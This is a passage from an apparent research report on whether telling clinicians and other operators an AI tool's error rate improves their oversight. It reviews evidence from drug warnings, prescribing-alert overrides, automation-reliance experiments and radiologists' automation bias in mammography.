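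If the supplier discloses only an average figure, an injured patient may be unable to sue anyone successfully. Suppose the screening tool clears a woman who has cancer. The supplier can argue that it disclosed the tool's sensitivity accurately, and the doctor can argue that it was reasonable to accept an all-clear that is so rarely wrong. Both may be right. According to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021), it is a "legal fiction" that AI only ever advises and that the clinician who fails to notice its mistake is therefore always at fault. The article argues that clinicians are unlikely to notice most such mistakes, particularly when their employer has told them that the system outperforms them. A patient would then struggle to prove negligence, so the article favors compensating injured patients without requiring proof of fault.

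## What drug warnings and prescribing alerts have done to doctors' decisions

The Eighth Circuit wrote in 1966, without any figures, that a warned doctor has an excellent chance of sparing the patient harm. Researchers have since studied dozens of drug warnings, usually by counting prescriptions before and after. Most of these warnings went to the whole profession at once. In the United States the strongest kind is the boxed warning, a prominent notice the FDA adds to a drug's label. Regulators and manufacturers also write to doctors directly or publish warnings in bulletins. Prescribing software instead interrupts a doctor who is about to order a risky drug for a particular patient.

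### How far prescribing falls

Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing*, pooled the evidence on British warnings. For each warning, they compared what doctors prescribed 12 months later with a projection of the earlier trend. Prescribing was 34% below the projection where the regulator had restricted or changed a drug's approved uses, and 11% below where it had only told doctors to be aware of a new risk. The method of delivery also seemed to matter, as prescribing fell by 47% after letters to doctors and 13% after bulletins. A gap remained (42% against 17%) among warnings that changed a drug's approved uses.

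These averages probably overstate the effect of warnings. Of the 40 studies Weatherburn and colleagues found, 26 concerned just four classes of drug, and most could not separate the effect of a warning from that of the research published before it. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation*, tried to avoid both problems. They used fixed criteria to select 24 advisories from Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US, and excluded any that coincided with another intervention. Their control was usually a country that had not issued a similar advisory at the time. After the 20 advisories that did not concern dosage, use of the drugs fell by an average of only 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, a study of a letter about the bladder drug mirabegron, notes that more robust studies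 tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

The same warning can also affect prescribing in some countries but not others. *Impact of EMA regulatory label changes on systemic diclofenac initiation* reports that after a 2013 European warning about the painkiller diclofenac, doctors in England, Scotland and the Netherlands immediately started fewer patients on it, but doctors in Denmark made no significant change.

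### Telling doctors what to do

Two warnings about antipsychotic drugs for people with dementia suggest that doctors respond to a specific instruction. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* (Guthrie, Clark and colleagues, 2013) followed patients aged 65 and over at 87 Scottish general practices from 2001 to 2011. In March 2004 the British regulator sent all prescribers an urgent letter about the risk of stroke. It told them that risperidone and olanzapine "should not be used" for the behavioural symptoms of dementia, and that they should review patients already taking drugs of this type. The share of dementia patients on an antipsychotic had been rising by 0.6 percentage points a quarter. After the letter, it dropped at once by 5.9 points and then stayed almost level.

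In March 2009, a bulletin with limited circulation extended the warning to all antipsychotics and asked doctors mainly to weigh the risks carefully. Prescribing did not drop immediately, but over the next two years the share of patients on an antipsychotic fell from 18.4% to 13.5%, apparently because doctors started fewer new patients on the drugs. Doctors had also taken more existing patients off antipsychotics just after the 2004 letter, which asked for reviews, but they did not do so after the 2009 bulletin, which made no such request.

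The Scottish comparison can't isolate the effect of naming an action, because the two warnings were also delivered differently, and other guidance on the drugs appeared around the time of the second. Morrow and colleagues found no significant difference between advisories that gave explicit prescribing advice and those that did not. But they counted even a recommendation to consider a drug's risk as explicit advice, which requires little more of doctors than the "be aware" messages in the British review. Doctors may well follow an instruction to stop using a drug more readily than one to bear its risk in mind.

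Evidence from Germany is harder to reconcile with this idea. In *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020) analysed 184,134 antibiotic prescriptions for chest and sinus infections in the state of Saxony. A letter in February 2008 warned doctors that moxifloxacin could cause life-threatening liver and skin reactions, but did not restrict its use. The drug's share of prescriptions for pneumonia fell from 29% in 2006–07 to 13% in 2009–10, and the statistical analysis dated the change to the first quarter of 2008. In January 2009 a second letter restricted oral moxifloxacin for pneumonia to cases where no other antibiotic could be used. Although this instruction was clearer, it had no detectable effect. In 2012 a third letter placed the same limits on a related drug, levofloxacin, and patients with pneumonia became 31% less likely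 to receive it.

News of a frightening danger can evidently change what doctors prescribe, even without instructions. Georgi and colleagues suggest that the 2009 letter failed because it came soon after the first letter and contained no important new information about side effects. They also found that many doctors switched to levofloxacin after the first letter. Its share of pneumonia prescriptions rose from 11% to 16% before it too needed a warning. The researchers want every warning to name suitable alternatives.

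### Fewer prescriptions, but for which patients?

Several drug warnings seem to have made doctors more cautious in general but to have done little for the patients most at risk. Doctors can prescribe a drug less often without getting better at identifying the patients it would harm. Similarly, people can rely less on AI advice overall (a change in response bias) without getting better at telling good advice from bad (discrimination).

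The classic failure of a drug warning involved the heartburn drug cisapride, which could cause fatal heart rhythms in people who had certain illnesses or took certain other medicines, including the common antibiotic erythromycin. In June 1998 the FDA expanded the boxed warning to set out who should not take cisapride, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals. Walter Smalley of Vanderbilt University and colleagues compared the year before with the year after in three insured populations. The share of cisapride users who should not have been taking it fell from 26% to 24% in one, from 30% to 28% in another and from 60% to 58% in the third. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills describes another study, which identified 4,414 cisapride prescriptions for patients who were also receiving a drug that should not be taken with it, according to the label. In half of these cases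 the same doctor had prescribed both drugs, and so had the facts needed to avoid the danger. Cisapride left the market in 2000.

The German letters about moxifloxacin and levofloxacin had a similar weakness. Those of 2009 and 2012 added disturbed heart rhythm to the listed side effects, but Georgi and colleagues found no sign that doctors particularly avoided the drugs in patients who already had that condition.

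Doctors do worse still when a warning requires them to keep checking. The diabetes drug troglitazone could damage the liver, and the FDA intervened four times to make doctors test for this. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, the share of patients given a liver function test before treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%. But only 13% had a follow-up test after five months on the drug, and fewer than 5% had all the required tests. In a 2012 review of 49 studies of FDA communications, Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues similarly found that after advisories calling for more monitoring, doctors generally prescribed less of the drug, but monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. *Many Federal drug risk alerts fail to achieve the recommended changes*, a US health agency's summary of the review, adds that warnings aimed at one group of patients also reduced use among people not at risk.

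In March 2020, the FDA gave the asthma drug montelukast a boxed warning because of reports of depression and suicidal thoughts. It advised doctors to decide case by case whether asthma patients should take the drug. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, followed monthly groups of roughly 600,000 to 750,000 commercially insured patients. The number starting montelukast each month fell by nearly 30%, from 5.8 to about 4.1 per 1,000 patients not already taking it. Two years later, overall use had fallen by only about 5%. The smaller drop may not mean that doctors ignored the warning, since patients who have taken a drug for years without trouble have some reason to continue. The pandemic began in the same month, but it is a less likely explanation for the decline because prescriptions for other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising. Use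 declined across all age groups and levels of severity, and Shanmugam and colleagues infer that the FDA may find it difficult to aim such warnings at particular patients. It is unclear whether the decline helped patients, because studies disagree about whether montelukast causes these symptoms.

A warning can do harm if doctors respond to it too strongly. Varenicline helps people stop smoking. After reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour, the FDA issued a first notice in November 2007, a public health advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009. Desai, Good and colleagues (2019), in *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the number of patients taking varenicline in the veterans' health system fell by 68.7% within a year of the advisory. Prescriptions under Medicaid, public insurance for people on low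 incomes, fell by 38.0%. In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric effects, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December.

Desai and colleagues estimate that about 20,500 veterans failed to quit smoking because fewer received varenicline, which may have led to 454 deaths. They assumed that use would otherwise have stayed at its 2008 level, and they took quitting and death rates from other populations. The veterans' health system had also added its own measures after a hostile congressional hearing, including a suicide-risk assessment before each patient started the drug. The FDA's warnings therefore cannot account for the whole decline in use.

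Few studies measure whether patients fared better. From the ten that could be reanalysed, Weatherburn and colleagues calculated that the harms the British regulator wanted to prevent fell by 10%, while unintended harms rose by 7%. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2020) covers two anaemia drugs that can cause blood clots and early death in people with cancer. Between 2005 and 2012, doctors treating veterans with anaemia caused by chemotherapy cut their use of one drug from 22% to about 1% of patients, and of the other from 11% to about 1%. However, use had begun to fall before the 2007 boxed warning, and neither clots nor deaths declined afterwards.

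### Alerts at the moment of prescribing

Doctors override most prescribing alerts, even though the alerts appear while the patient's record is open and before the order is placed. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of the 7,098 drug-interaction alerts they received in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

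Whether an override rate of 92% is careless depends on which alerts the doctors overrode, which the rate doesn't show. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts matter. A doctor who accepts only those 10 and a doctor who accepts 10 of the others both override 90%, but only the first protects any patients. In one intensive care unit covered by Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode about 80% of allergy alerts and 87% of interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 83% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but none of the interaction overrides.

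Doctors may also override an alert because they already know about the danger and have allowed for it. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) cites work by Yeh and colleagues in which doctors overrode 91.5% of alerts. The doctors already knew about 82% of the interactions, and they simply ignored only 2.1% of the alerts.

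In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) looked more closely at what doctors do after an override, at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. A committee had trimmed the alert rules to reduce false alarms. The software blocked doctors from prescribing the most dangerous drug pairs. For pairs likely to cause serious injury, doctors could override the alert by choosing a reason from a list. The software generated 24,849 alerts over three years, and doctors accepted 40%. The researchers then checked eight overrides by each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, 496 in all, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The others exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or heart damage.

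Doctors often failed to do the monitoring they had promised when they appropriately overrode a warning. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended", but the charts showed that only 43 of these patients (35.5%) were monitored. Across the whole sample, 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both appropriate and followed by the necessary action. The doctors studied were the heaviest overriders, so others may have done better. Choosing "will monitor as recommended" also records that the doctor saw the warning and undertook to act on it, which could count against the doctor if the patient later sued.

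Whether an override is judged appropriate also depends on who is judging. Poly and colleagues list another study, by Nanji and colleagues, that covered outpatient alerts from the same three years and had the same 60.2% override rate for drug interactions, but its reviewers found only 12% of those overrides appropriate. Inappropriate overrides still seem to cause harm, since all five studies in the review that looked for it linked them to more adverse drug events.

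### Alert fatigue and forced interruptions

Clinicians who see too many irrelevant alerts may start dismissing all of them, including the important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. Poly and colleagues blame systems with low specificity, which raise many false alarms, and alerts that do not explain what triggered them. A doctor who has checked dozens of alerts and found nothing wrong learns that checking is usually a waste of time. That may be true of the average alert, but a doctor who dismisses alerts without reading them will also dismiss the rare one that could have saved a patient.

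Alert fatigue can't explain every override. The alerts that Slight and colleagues counted averaged about 14 per prescriber over three years, roughly five a year, yet doctors overrode 60% of them. The same doctors also received alerts about allergies, duplicate drugs and kidney function, so they may have been tired of alerts in general. Even so, a hospital that removes false alarms should not expect doctors to accept most of the remaining alerts.

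Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan tried making prescribing alerts difficult to override. When a doctor ordered a drug pair that the official product information ruled out or advised against, the software blocked the order until the doctor got that day's password from a pharmacist and entered it with a reason. Nasuhara and colleagues counted 170 of these alerts in a year, after merging repeated alerts for the same patient and drug pair. Doctors cancelled 59 of the orders and overrode the other 111 alerts (65.3%).

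The cancelled orders included some high-risk combinations, so the system may well have prevented harm, but the study did not compare it with ordinary alerts. Even with the password, doctors gave nearly all their reasons as "others". Some doctors had evidently thought about the pair and still wanted to prescribe it. Nasuhara and colleagues found no recorded incidents from the interactions after these overrides, but with only 111 cases the true rate could still be as high as about 2.7%. They consider the system useful for safety, but warn that the extra work could overburden doctors and make alert fatigue worse.

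### From drug warnings to error rates

Nearly all these warnings and alerts concern a specific drug or combination, so a doctor can often follow them by changing one decision, such as prescribing a different antibiotic or cancelling the order. A radiologist who learns that a screening tool misses one cancer in ten has no single decision to change, because the figure doesn't identify which scans the tool gets wrong. The radiologist can use the tool less, or keep using it and recheck the scans it marks as clear.

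Doctors responded to the varenicline warnings by prescribing the drug less, which probably left patients worse off. A hospital could make the same mistake by abandoning a good AI tool because its published error rate sounded alarming. Rechecking the cases the tool marks as clear is more like the liver testing for troglitazone, which doctors had to repeat for months in patients who mostly had no liver problems. Few doctors kept up the testing, even though the FDA had told them exactly which test to order.

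Doctors may not act on a figure even when it describes the patient in front of them. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* (2024) pooled seven trials that communicated patients' risk of heart disease and measured whether clinicians prescribed more medication to reduce it. The increase was not statistically significant, although the confidence interval was wide enough to include a useful effect. An AI tool's average error rate is less specific to the individual patient than these risk figures.

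An AI supplier that discloses a specific weakness, such as missing tumours in dense breast tissue, could also tell users what to do about it, as the British regulator did in its 2004 letter. It might tell radiologists to give every scan of dense tissue a full second reading. The cisapride study suggests that many radiologists would still fail to pick out the relevant patients. Software could mark the scans for them, but each mark would be another alert, and radiologists would soon notice that most marked scans were normal.

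## Experiments that told operators how often the machine errs

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have directly tested what people do with a machine's error rate, which studies of drug warnings can't show. In a typical experiment, they build a machine that makes mistakes at a known rate, tell users the rate, and record when users accept its output and when they check it. Most of the known participants are students or online workers, so the results may not hold for doctors and judges. The main evidence about experts comes from one experiment with flying instructors.

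### The drone experiment

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 university students two jobs at once. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood in for steering a swarm of drones. The student also had to report any person in a set of four photos from the drones. An automated detector examined the photos first. If it detected someone, a red alert appeared and a synthetic voice said "Danger". Otherwise the detector stayed silent. The student could accept the detector's output or switch screens to check the photos, which hid the steering display. Each trial lasted ten seconds and was worth up to 10 points for steering and 5 for detection.

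Every student completed 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a better one. A threat appeared in 15 of each 50 trials. The less reliable detector flagged 13 of the 15 threats and raised false alarms in 11 of the 35 trials without one. Du and colleagues divided the students into three groups and gave each a different measure of the detector's performance. One group learned the overall success rate (the accuracy), another learned the two predictive values, and the last learned the hit rate and correct rejection rate (the sensitivity and specificity). Before starting, students had to calculate their group's measure correctly from an example, and the detector's figures stayed on screen throughout the trials.

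| Less reliable detector | Predictive values | Overall success rate | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures disclosed | 54% of alarms and 92% of silences right | 74% of outputs right | 87% of threats flagged, 69% of non-threats cleared |
| Silences accepted without looking | 84% | 47% | 38% |
| Alarms accepted without looking | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| Detection accuracy | 86.0% | 84.1% | 85.1% |
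| Steering score (out of 10) | 6.95 | 6.66 | 5.97 |
| Total score (out of 15) | 10.97 | 10.58 | 9.93 |

Students who knew the predictive values accepted more of the detector's silences than the other groups. With the better detector, which was right 90% of the time, the three groups accepted 91%, 80% and 60% of silences, in the same order as in the table. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted alarms, how much they trusted the detector or how accurately they detected threats. The gain in total score came from better steering. Students who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates kept switching to the photos, steered worst and had the lowest total scores. Students who knew the overall success rate had total scores about as good as those who knew the predictive values, even though the overall rate doesn't distinguish alarms from silences.

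Du and colleagues think the hit and correct rejection rates did badly because they are hard to use. To work out how far to trust the machine's silence, a student would have had to combine them with the base rate, which the researchers did not disclose. The researchers acknowledge that students who knew the base rate might have used these rates better. They still advise against presenting these rates alone, although doctors often receive only these figures for a new test.

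### Better reliance and worse checking

An overseer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and none of the three groups detected threats significantly better than the others. The students given predictive values scored well because they checked fewer of the trials in which the detector gave no alarm. Nobody could tell a correct silence from a missed threat without opening the photos, so a group that accepted 84% of silences presumably let through about 84% of the threats the detector missed. The group given hit and correct rejection rates would have let through about 38%. The experiment could hardly have revealed this difference, since the detector missed only two threats in 50 trials and the gap amounts to less than one extra mistake per student. The group given predictive values may also have made up for the difference by checking more alarms.

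Du and colleagues argued that if 92% of silences are right, an operator needs to check only 8 in every 100, and they judged the students' reliance against that benchmark. Students given predictive values came closest to it. But operators don't know which 8 silences are wrong, and if they choose 8 at random, they will catch only 8% of the missed threats. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, notes that matching one's reliance to the machine's success rate, known as probability matching, often leads to poor detection. If every silence looks alike, it is usually better to check all of them or none, depending on how much effort checking takes and how much harm a miss does. In the drone task, checking a silent trial gave the student a 1 in 13 chance of saving 5 points, an average gain of less than 0.4 points, so ignoring the photos was probably the right policy.

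The same benchmark would be of little use in a screening clinic. A radiologist who applied it to the screening tool from the first section would reread about 50 of the 94,575 all-clears and almost certainly find none of the 50 missed cancers. The radiologist would have relied on the tool in the way the disclosed figures seemed to justify, but would still have signed the report for every patient whose cancer was missed. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may do well by accepting everything from an accurate system, but that this is compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

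Predictive values still have an advantage over an overall rate. There is one for alarms and one for silences, so operators can concentrate their checks on whichever output is more often wrong. In Schuler's reanalysis of the drone experiment, students given predictive values seemed to do this. By the end of their trials with the less reliable detector, 14 of the 20 were accepting nearly every silence and 11 were checking nearly every alarm. Students in the other groups did not treat alarms and silences so differently. Even with the more reliable detector, fewer students accepted nearly every silence after learning its overall success rate (10) or its hit and correct rejection rates (8). How the researchers expressed the error rate may have influenced reliance on silences more than the detector's reliability did.

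### Disclosure compared with no disclosure

Every student in the drone experiment received some figures, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure is better than telling people nothing. Schuler ran a follow-up with 78 students to test this. They did the same two jobs for 100 trials, using a detector whose alarms were right 67% of the time and whose silences were right 75% of the time. One group learned these predictive values as percentages and another as counts. A control group, whose results came from an earlier experiment in the same dissertation, received no figures. Neither form of disclosure significantly changed the scores for detection or steering, or the total score.

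Disclosure did seem to help students settle on a strategy sooner. In the first 25 trials, students who received counts accepted 48% of silences, compared with 28% in the control group. By the last 25 trials the gap had narrowed to 54% against 42%, and overall the groups did not differ significantly in how many silences they accepted. Counts make it much easier for doctors to calculate what a test result means, as the trial in the review by Whiting and colleagues showed, but in Schuler's experiment they did not help students find the threats. Their clearest effect was that more students stopped checking. In the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students with counts accepted nearly every silence, compared with 4 of the 26 in the control group, although one silence in four concealed a threat.

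Some earlier experiments were more favourable. Du and colleagues and Schuler summarise several of them, but don't describe the participants as trained soldiers, pilots or sonar operators. Wang and colleagues (2009) asked participants to distinguish friends from enemies in a simulated combat task. An automated aid labelled each soldier "friendly", which was always correct, or "unknown", which could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral. Half the participants were told the aid's positive predictive value, and they relied on the aid more appropriately than the other half. Disclosure suited this aid unusually well because only the "unknown" label was uncertain, and the disclosed figure described that label. A radiologist worried about missed cancers, by contrast, must deal with errors scattered among thousands of all-clear results.

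Walliser and colleagues (2016) had participants supervise four simulated drones with software that identified targets as enemy or friendly. Participants who knew the software's overall accuracy used a better strategy and performed better. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had participants search 200 slides of military terrain for a camouflaged soldier, with help from either a machine or a person. The half who then learned how many mistakes their helper had made rated the helper more favourably than the other half did. That could have been good or bad, since a higher opinion of a helper doesn't make its mistakes easier to spot.

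Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) found no apparent benefit from disclosure. Their participants had to steer, manage fuel and watch gauges that automation usually reset when the readings became abnormal. They were told that the automation's hit rate was either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%". They seemed no better at the task than participants in a previous study who had received no figures. This is weak evidence because it compares separate studies, and the participants received only a vague description of the hit rate, the measure that Du and colleagues later found least useful. On balance, the experiments in this section suggest that an overall rate or a predictive value can help people divide their attention between tasks, but they offer little evidence that either helps people catch more of a machine's mistakes.

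### Learning the rate from experience

Students in the drone experiments learned after each trial whether they had been right. Those given no figures could therefore work out the detector's reliability themselves, which may be why disclosure added so little in Schuler's follow-up. Psychologists have found that people decide differently when they are told the odds than when they learn them from repeated outcomes. Chen, Xiong and colleagues, in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, applied this idea to software that warns of fraudulent emails and websites. They noted that most automation research had let participants learn a system's reliability from experience, even though users outside the laboratory may well be told it instead.

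Experience with an aid can correct an overstated description of its reliability. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) ran a warehouse simulation with an aid that was right 75% of the time. They told each participant that its reliability was 90%, 75% or 60%, and the participants believed these figures at first. After the first day, those who had heard 90% judged the aid's reliability about correctly, but those who had heard 60% went on underrating it until the experiment ended, even when it lasted four days. Despite these different beliefs, the groups used the aid in much the same way.

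People can evidently hold different beliefs about a machine's error rate without behaving differently. If doctors are similar, a supplier that overstates its tool's accuracy may weaken their checking less than expected, but an honest figure may also improve it less. Suppliers that give false figures could also more easily use the argument that succeeded in *Ackermann*, that a better warning would not have changed the doctor's decision.

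Experience corrects people's reliance on a machine only when they find out whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, a 2026 study, tested this with advice from a language model. Participants who received the correct answer after each question adjusted their reliance to the model's accuracy within a few interactions. Such immediate feedback may be unusual in practice, because people usually consult a language model about things they don't already know, and the results of financial, dietary or career advice may take a long time to appear.

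A radiologist may wait months to learn that an all-clear was wrong, and the clinicians using the Epic Sepsis Model did not discover its error rate from their own patients. Experiments with constant feedback may therefore understate the value of disclosing error rates to people who get none. Disclosure may also matter more when a system's output misleads users. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, participants had more trouble judging when to rely on its advice. With balanced data, their judgment improved over time.

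### Confidence in a particular answer

A confidence score can vary from case to case, unlike an average error rate. The best evidence that such scores help experts comes from *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006). In the study, 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability. The others received continually updated information about its confidence.

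The pilots with updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. The experiment directly compared an average with information about the current case, and pilots did better with information about the current case. But they could also see how the aircraft responded to their actions, which gave them a second way to discover a mistake. A judge or radiologist seldom learns so quickly that a decision was wrong.

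Other attempts to show how likely an output is to be right have had mixed results. Neyedli and colleagues (2011) used the same combat identification task as Wang and colleagues, but varied how the screen showed the predictive value. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately, and were better at telling friend from foe, when the value was integrated into the display rather than shown separately. A random mesh pattern also worked better than a pie chart. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) used rings to mark how likely each simulated sonar return was to be a real target. The rings changed where participants looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at distinguishing targets from noise. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) compared a plain alarm with one that had four levels of likelihood. Their six students completed roughly 8,000 trials and did better with the four-level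 alarm only when their other task was difficult.

A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and for some AI systems it isn't. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, and more than 420 online participants on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. The model's confidence was similar for correct and incorrect answers. Letting people decide when the model's confidence was low raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between them would have corrected less than a third of the model's errors.

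Confidence scores that track an AI's accuracy do not reliably lead people to reject its wrong verdicts either. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, the AI's accuracy rose with its confidence. The online raters learned that the confidence percentage was roughly the chance that the AI had reached the right rating, and several notices warned them that its material could mislead. But when the AI was unsure and its verdict was wrong, raters who saw the verdict and the confidence score did significantly worse than raters who worked alone. Raters who saw the verdict without the score also did somewhat worse, but not significantly.

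### Conditions of failure and evidence to check

A developer can also describe the circumstances in which a system tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a 2026 paper that tabulates earlier experiments, distinguishes these descriptions from warnings attached to individual outputs. Talone (2019) tested such descriptions in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, using a virtual-reality search operation. Participants guarded the edge of an area while a robot searched it for objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some surroundings and 10% in others. Participants who knew which factors affected its reliability relied on it more when it performed well and less when it performed badly. Raising the stakes of a missed object made no difference.

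This result supports telling radiologists that a tool often misses tumours in dense breast tissue, instead of giving them only its average sensitivity. But the robot was almost useless in the bad surroundings, so anyone who knew this had an easy decision. A diagnostic tool might be right 92% of the time on one kind of scan and 85% on another. A radiologist who knew both figures would have reason to take more care with the second kind, but most of the tool's answers there would be right, and the radiologist would still have to find the wrong ones.

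For that, people need some way to check. Manzey and colleagues (2014), whose work Schuler reviews, ran four experiments in a simulated chemical plant. When participants could not verify alarms, they ignored many of them if the system's alarms were usually false. They ignored far fewer when they could look up more information about each alarm, even when doing so took more effort. But participants started ignoring alarms again when their other task became more demanding. Access to evidence helped most when people had time to use it, which fits the conditions for effective oversight described earlier.

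Evidence also worked better than confidence scores in the fact-checking experiments. Jain and colleagues showed some raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. On the low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters working alone. On the low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged incorrectly, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence therefore helped raters agree with the AI when it was right and did not mislead them when it was wrong, but there is no clear sign that it helped them catch the AI's mistakes.

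Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with another form of help. On the questions where the AI was least confident, they showed participants its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Participants improved by 17.4 percentage points where the AI's suggestions were right, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where the suggestions were wrong. An overseer whose accuracy rises in this way is mostly learning from the system, which may be a good use of AI advice but adds little protection against the system's errors.

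### Cues that make wrong advice more persuasive

More detail about an AI's answer can also lead people to accept it uncritically. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 online participants to judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photos and written specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the photos and specifications pointed to the same conclusion. When participants could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. When they could see a disagreement, their decisions did not change. Following the advice more would have made sense if agreement had predicted accuracy, but in this study it did not.

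Agreement between separate AI systems can have a similar effect on people who know their subject. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of quiz teams working with AI, teams that first had the right answer abandoned it for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when AIs agreed on the wrong answer. When a team was wrong and one AI confirmed its mistake, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used the AI. One strong team gave the AI too little weight and one weak team gave it too much, while middling teams came closest to the right weight.

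An overseer who is unsure could withhold judgment and ask someone else, but access to AI seems to make that less likely. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with AI advice hardly ever suspended judgment, although the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid them for accuracy, they consulted the AI less and answered more accurately, but were still far less willing to admit that they did not know. The researchers suggest that a fluent answer lowers how much people feel they need to know before responding. Doctors have professional reasons for caution that online participants lack, but they also have to make a decision about every patient.

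Practice changes which kinds of help are useful. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters after they had gained experience, the raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer improved their performance on the sentences where the AI was unsure. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score made them significantly less accurate than raters who worked alone. The raters were still not professional fact-checkers, but the result suggests that a disclosure novices can use safely may need fresh testing before a hospital gives it to specialists.

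## Wrong AI suggestions in breast imaging and other diagnosis

The students and online raters in most of those experiments had little expertise with which to judge the AI's suggestions. A radiologist can examine the scan and see that a suggestion is wrong. To test whether radiologists and other clinicians do this, medical researchers insert mistakes into an AI's advice and count how many the clinicians fail to catch.

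Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays). Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had only simulated one. The ratings used BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images where 1 and 2 mean benign, 3 means uncertain, and 4 and 5 point to cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez, who reviewed the experiment, reports the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

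| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Implied total for the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column applies the first figure to the 28 mammograms with a right suggestion and the second to the 12 with a wrong one. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, the same as the simulated AI. The very experienced radiologists roughly matched that score, and the others did worse. All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Experience seems to have made the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad, without making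 them more suspicious of advice in general.

These figures don't show that radiologists accept most of an AI's mistakes in practice, because the simulated system was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done without AI. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since a doctor who confuses category 4 with category 5 would probably order a biopsy in either case.

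The first 10 mammograms also gave the radiologists a misleading impression of the system. Ten right answers are weak evidence of reliability, because a system that errs 10% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right. Nobody gave the radiologists an error rate, so we don't know whether one would have made them more careful.

### Experience and training

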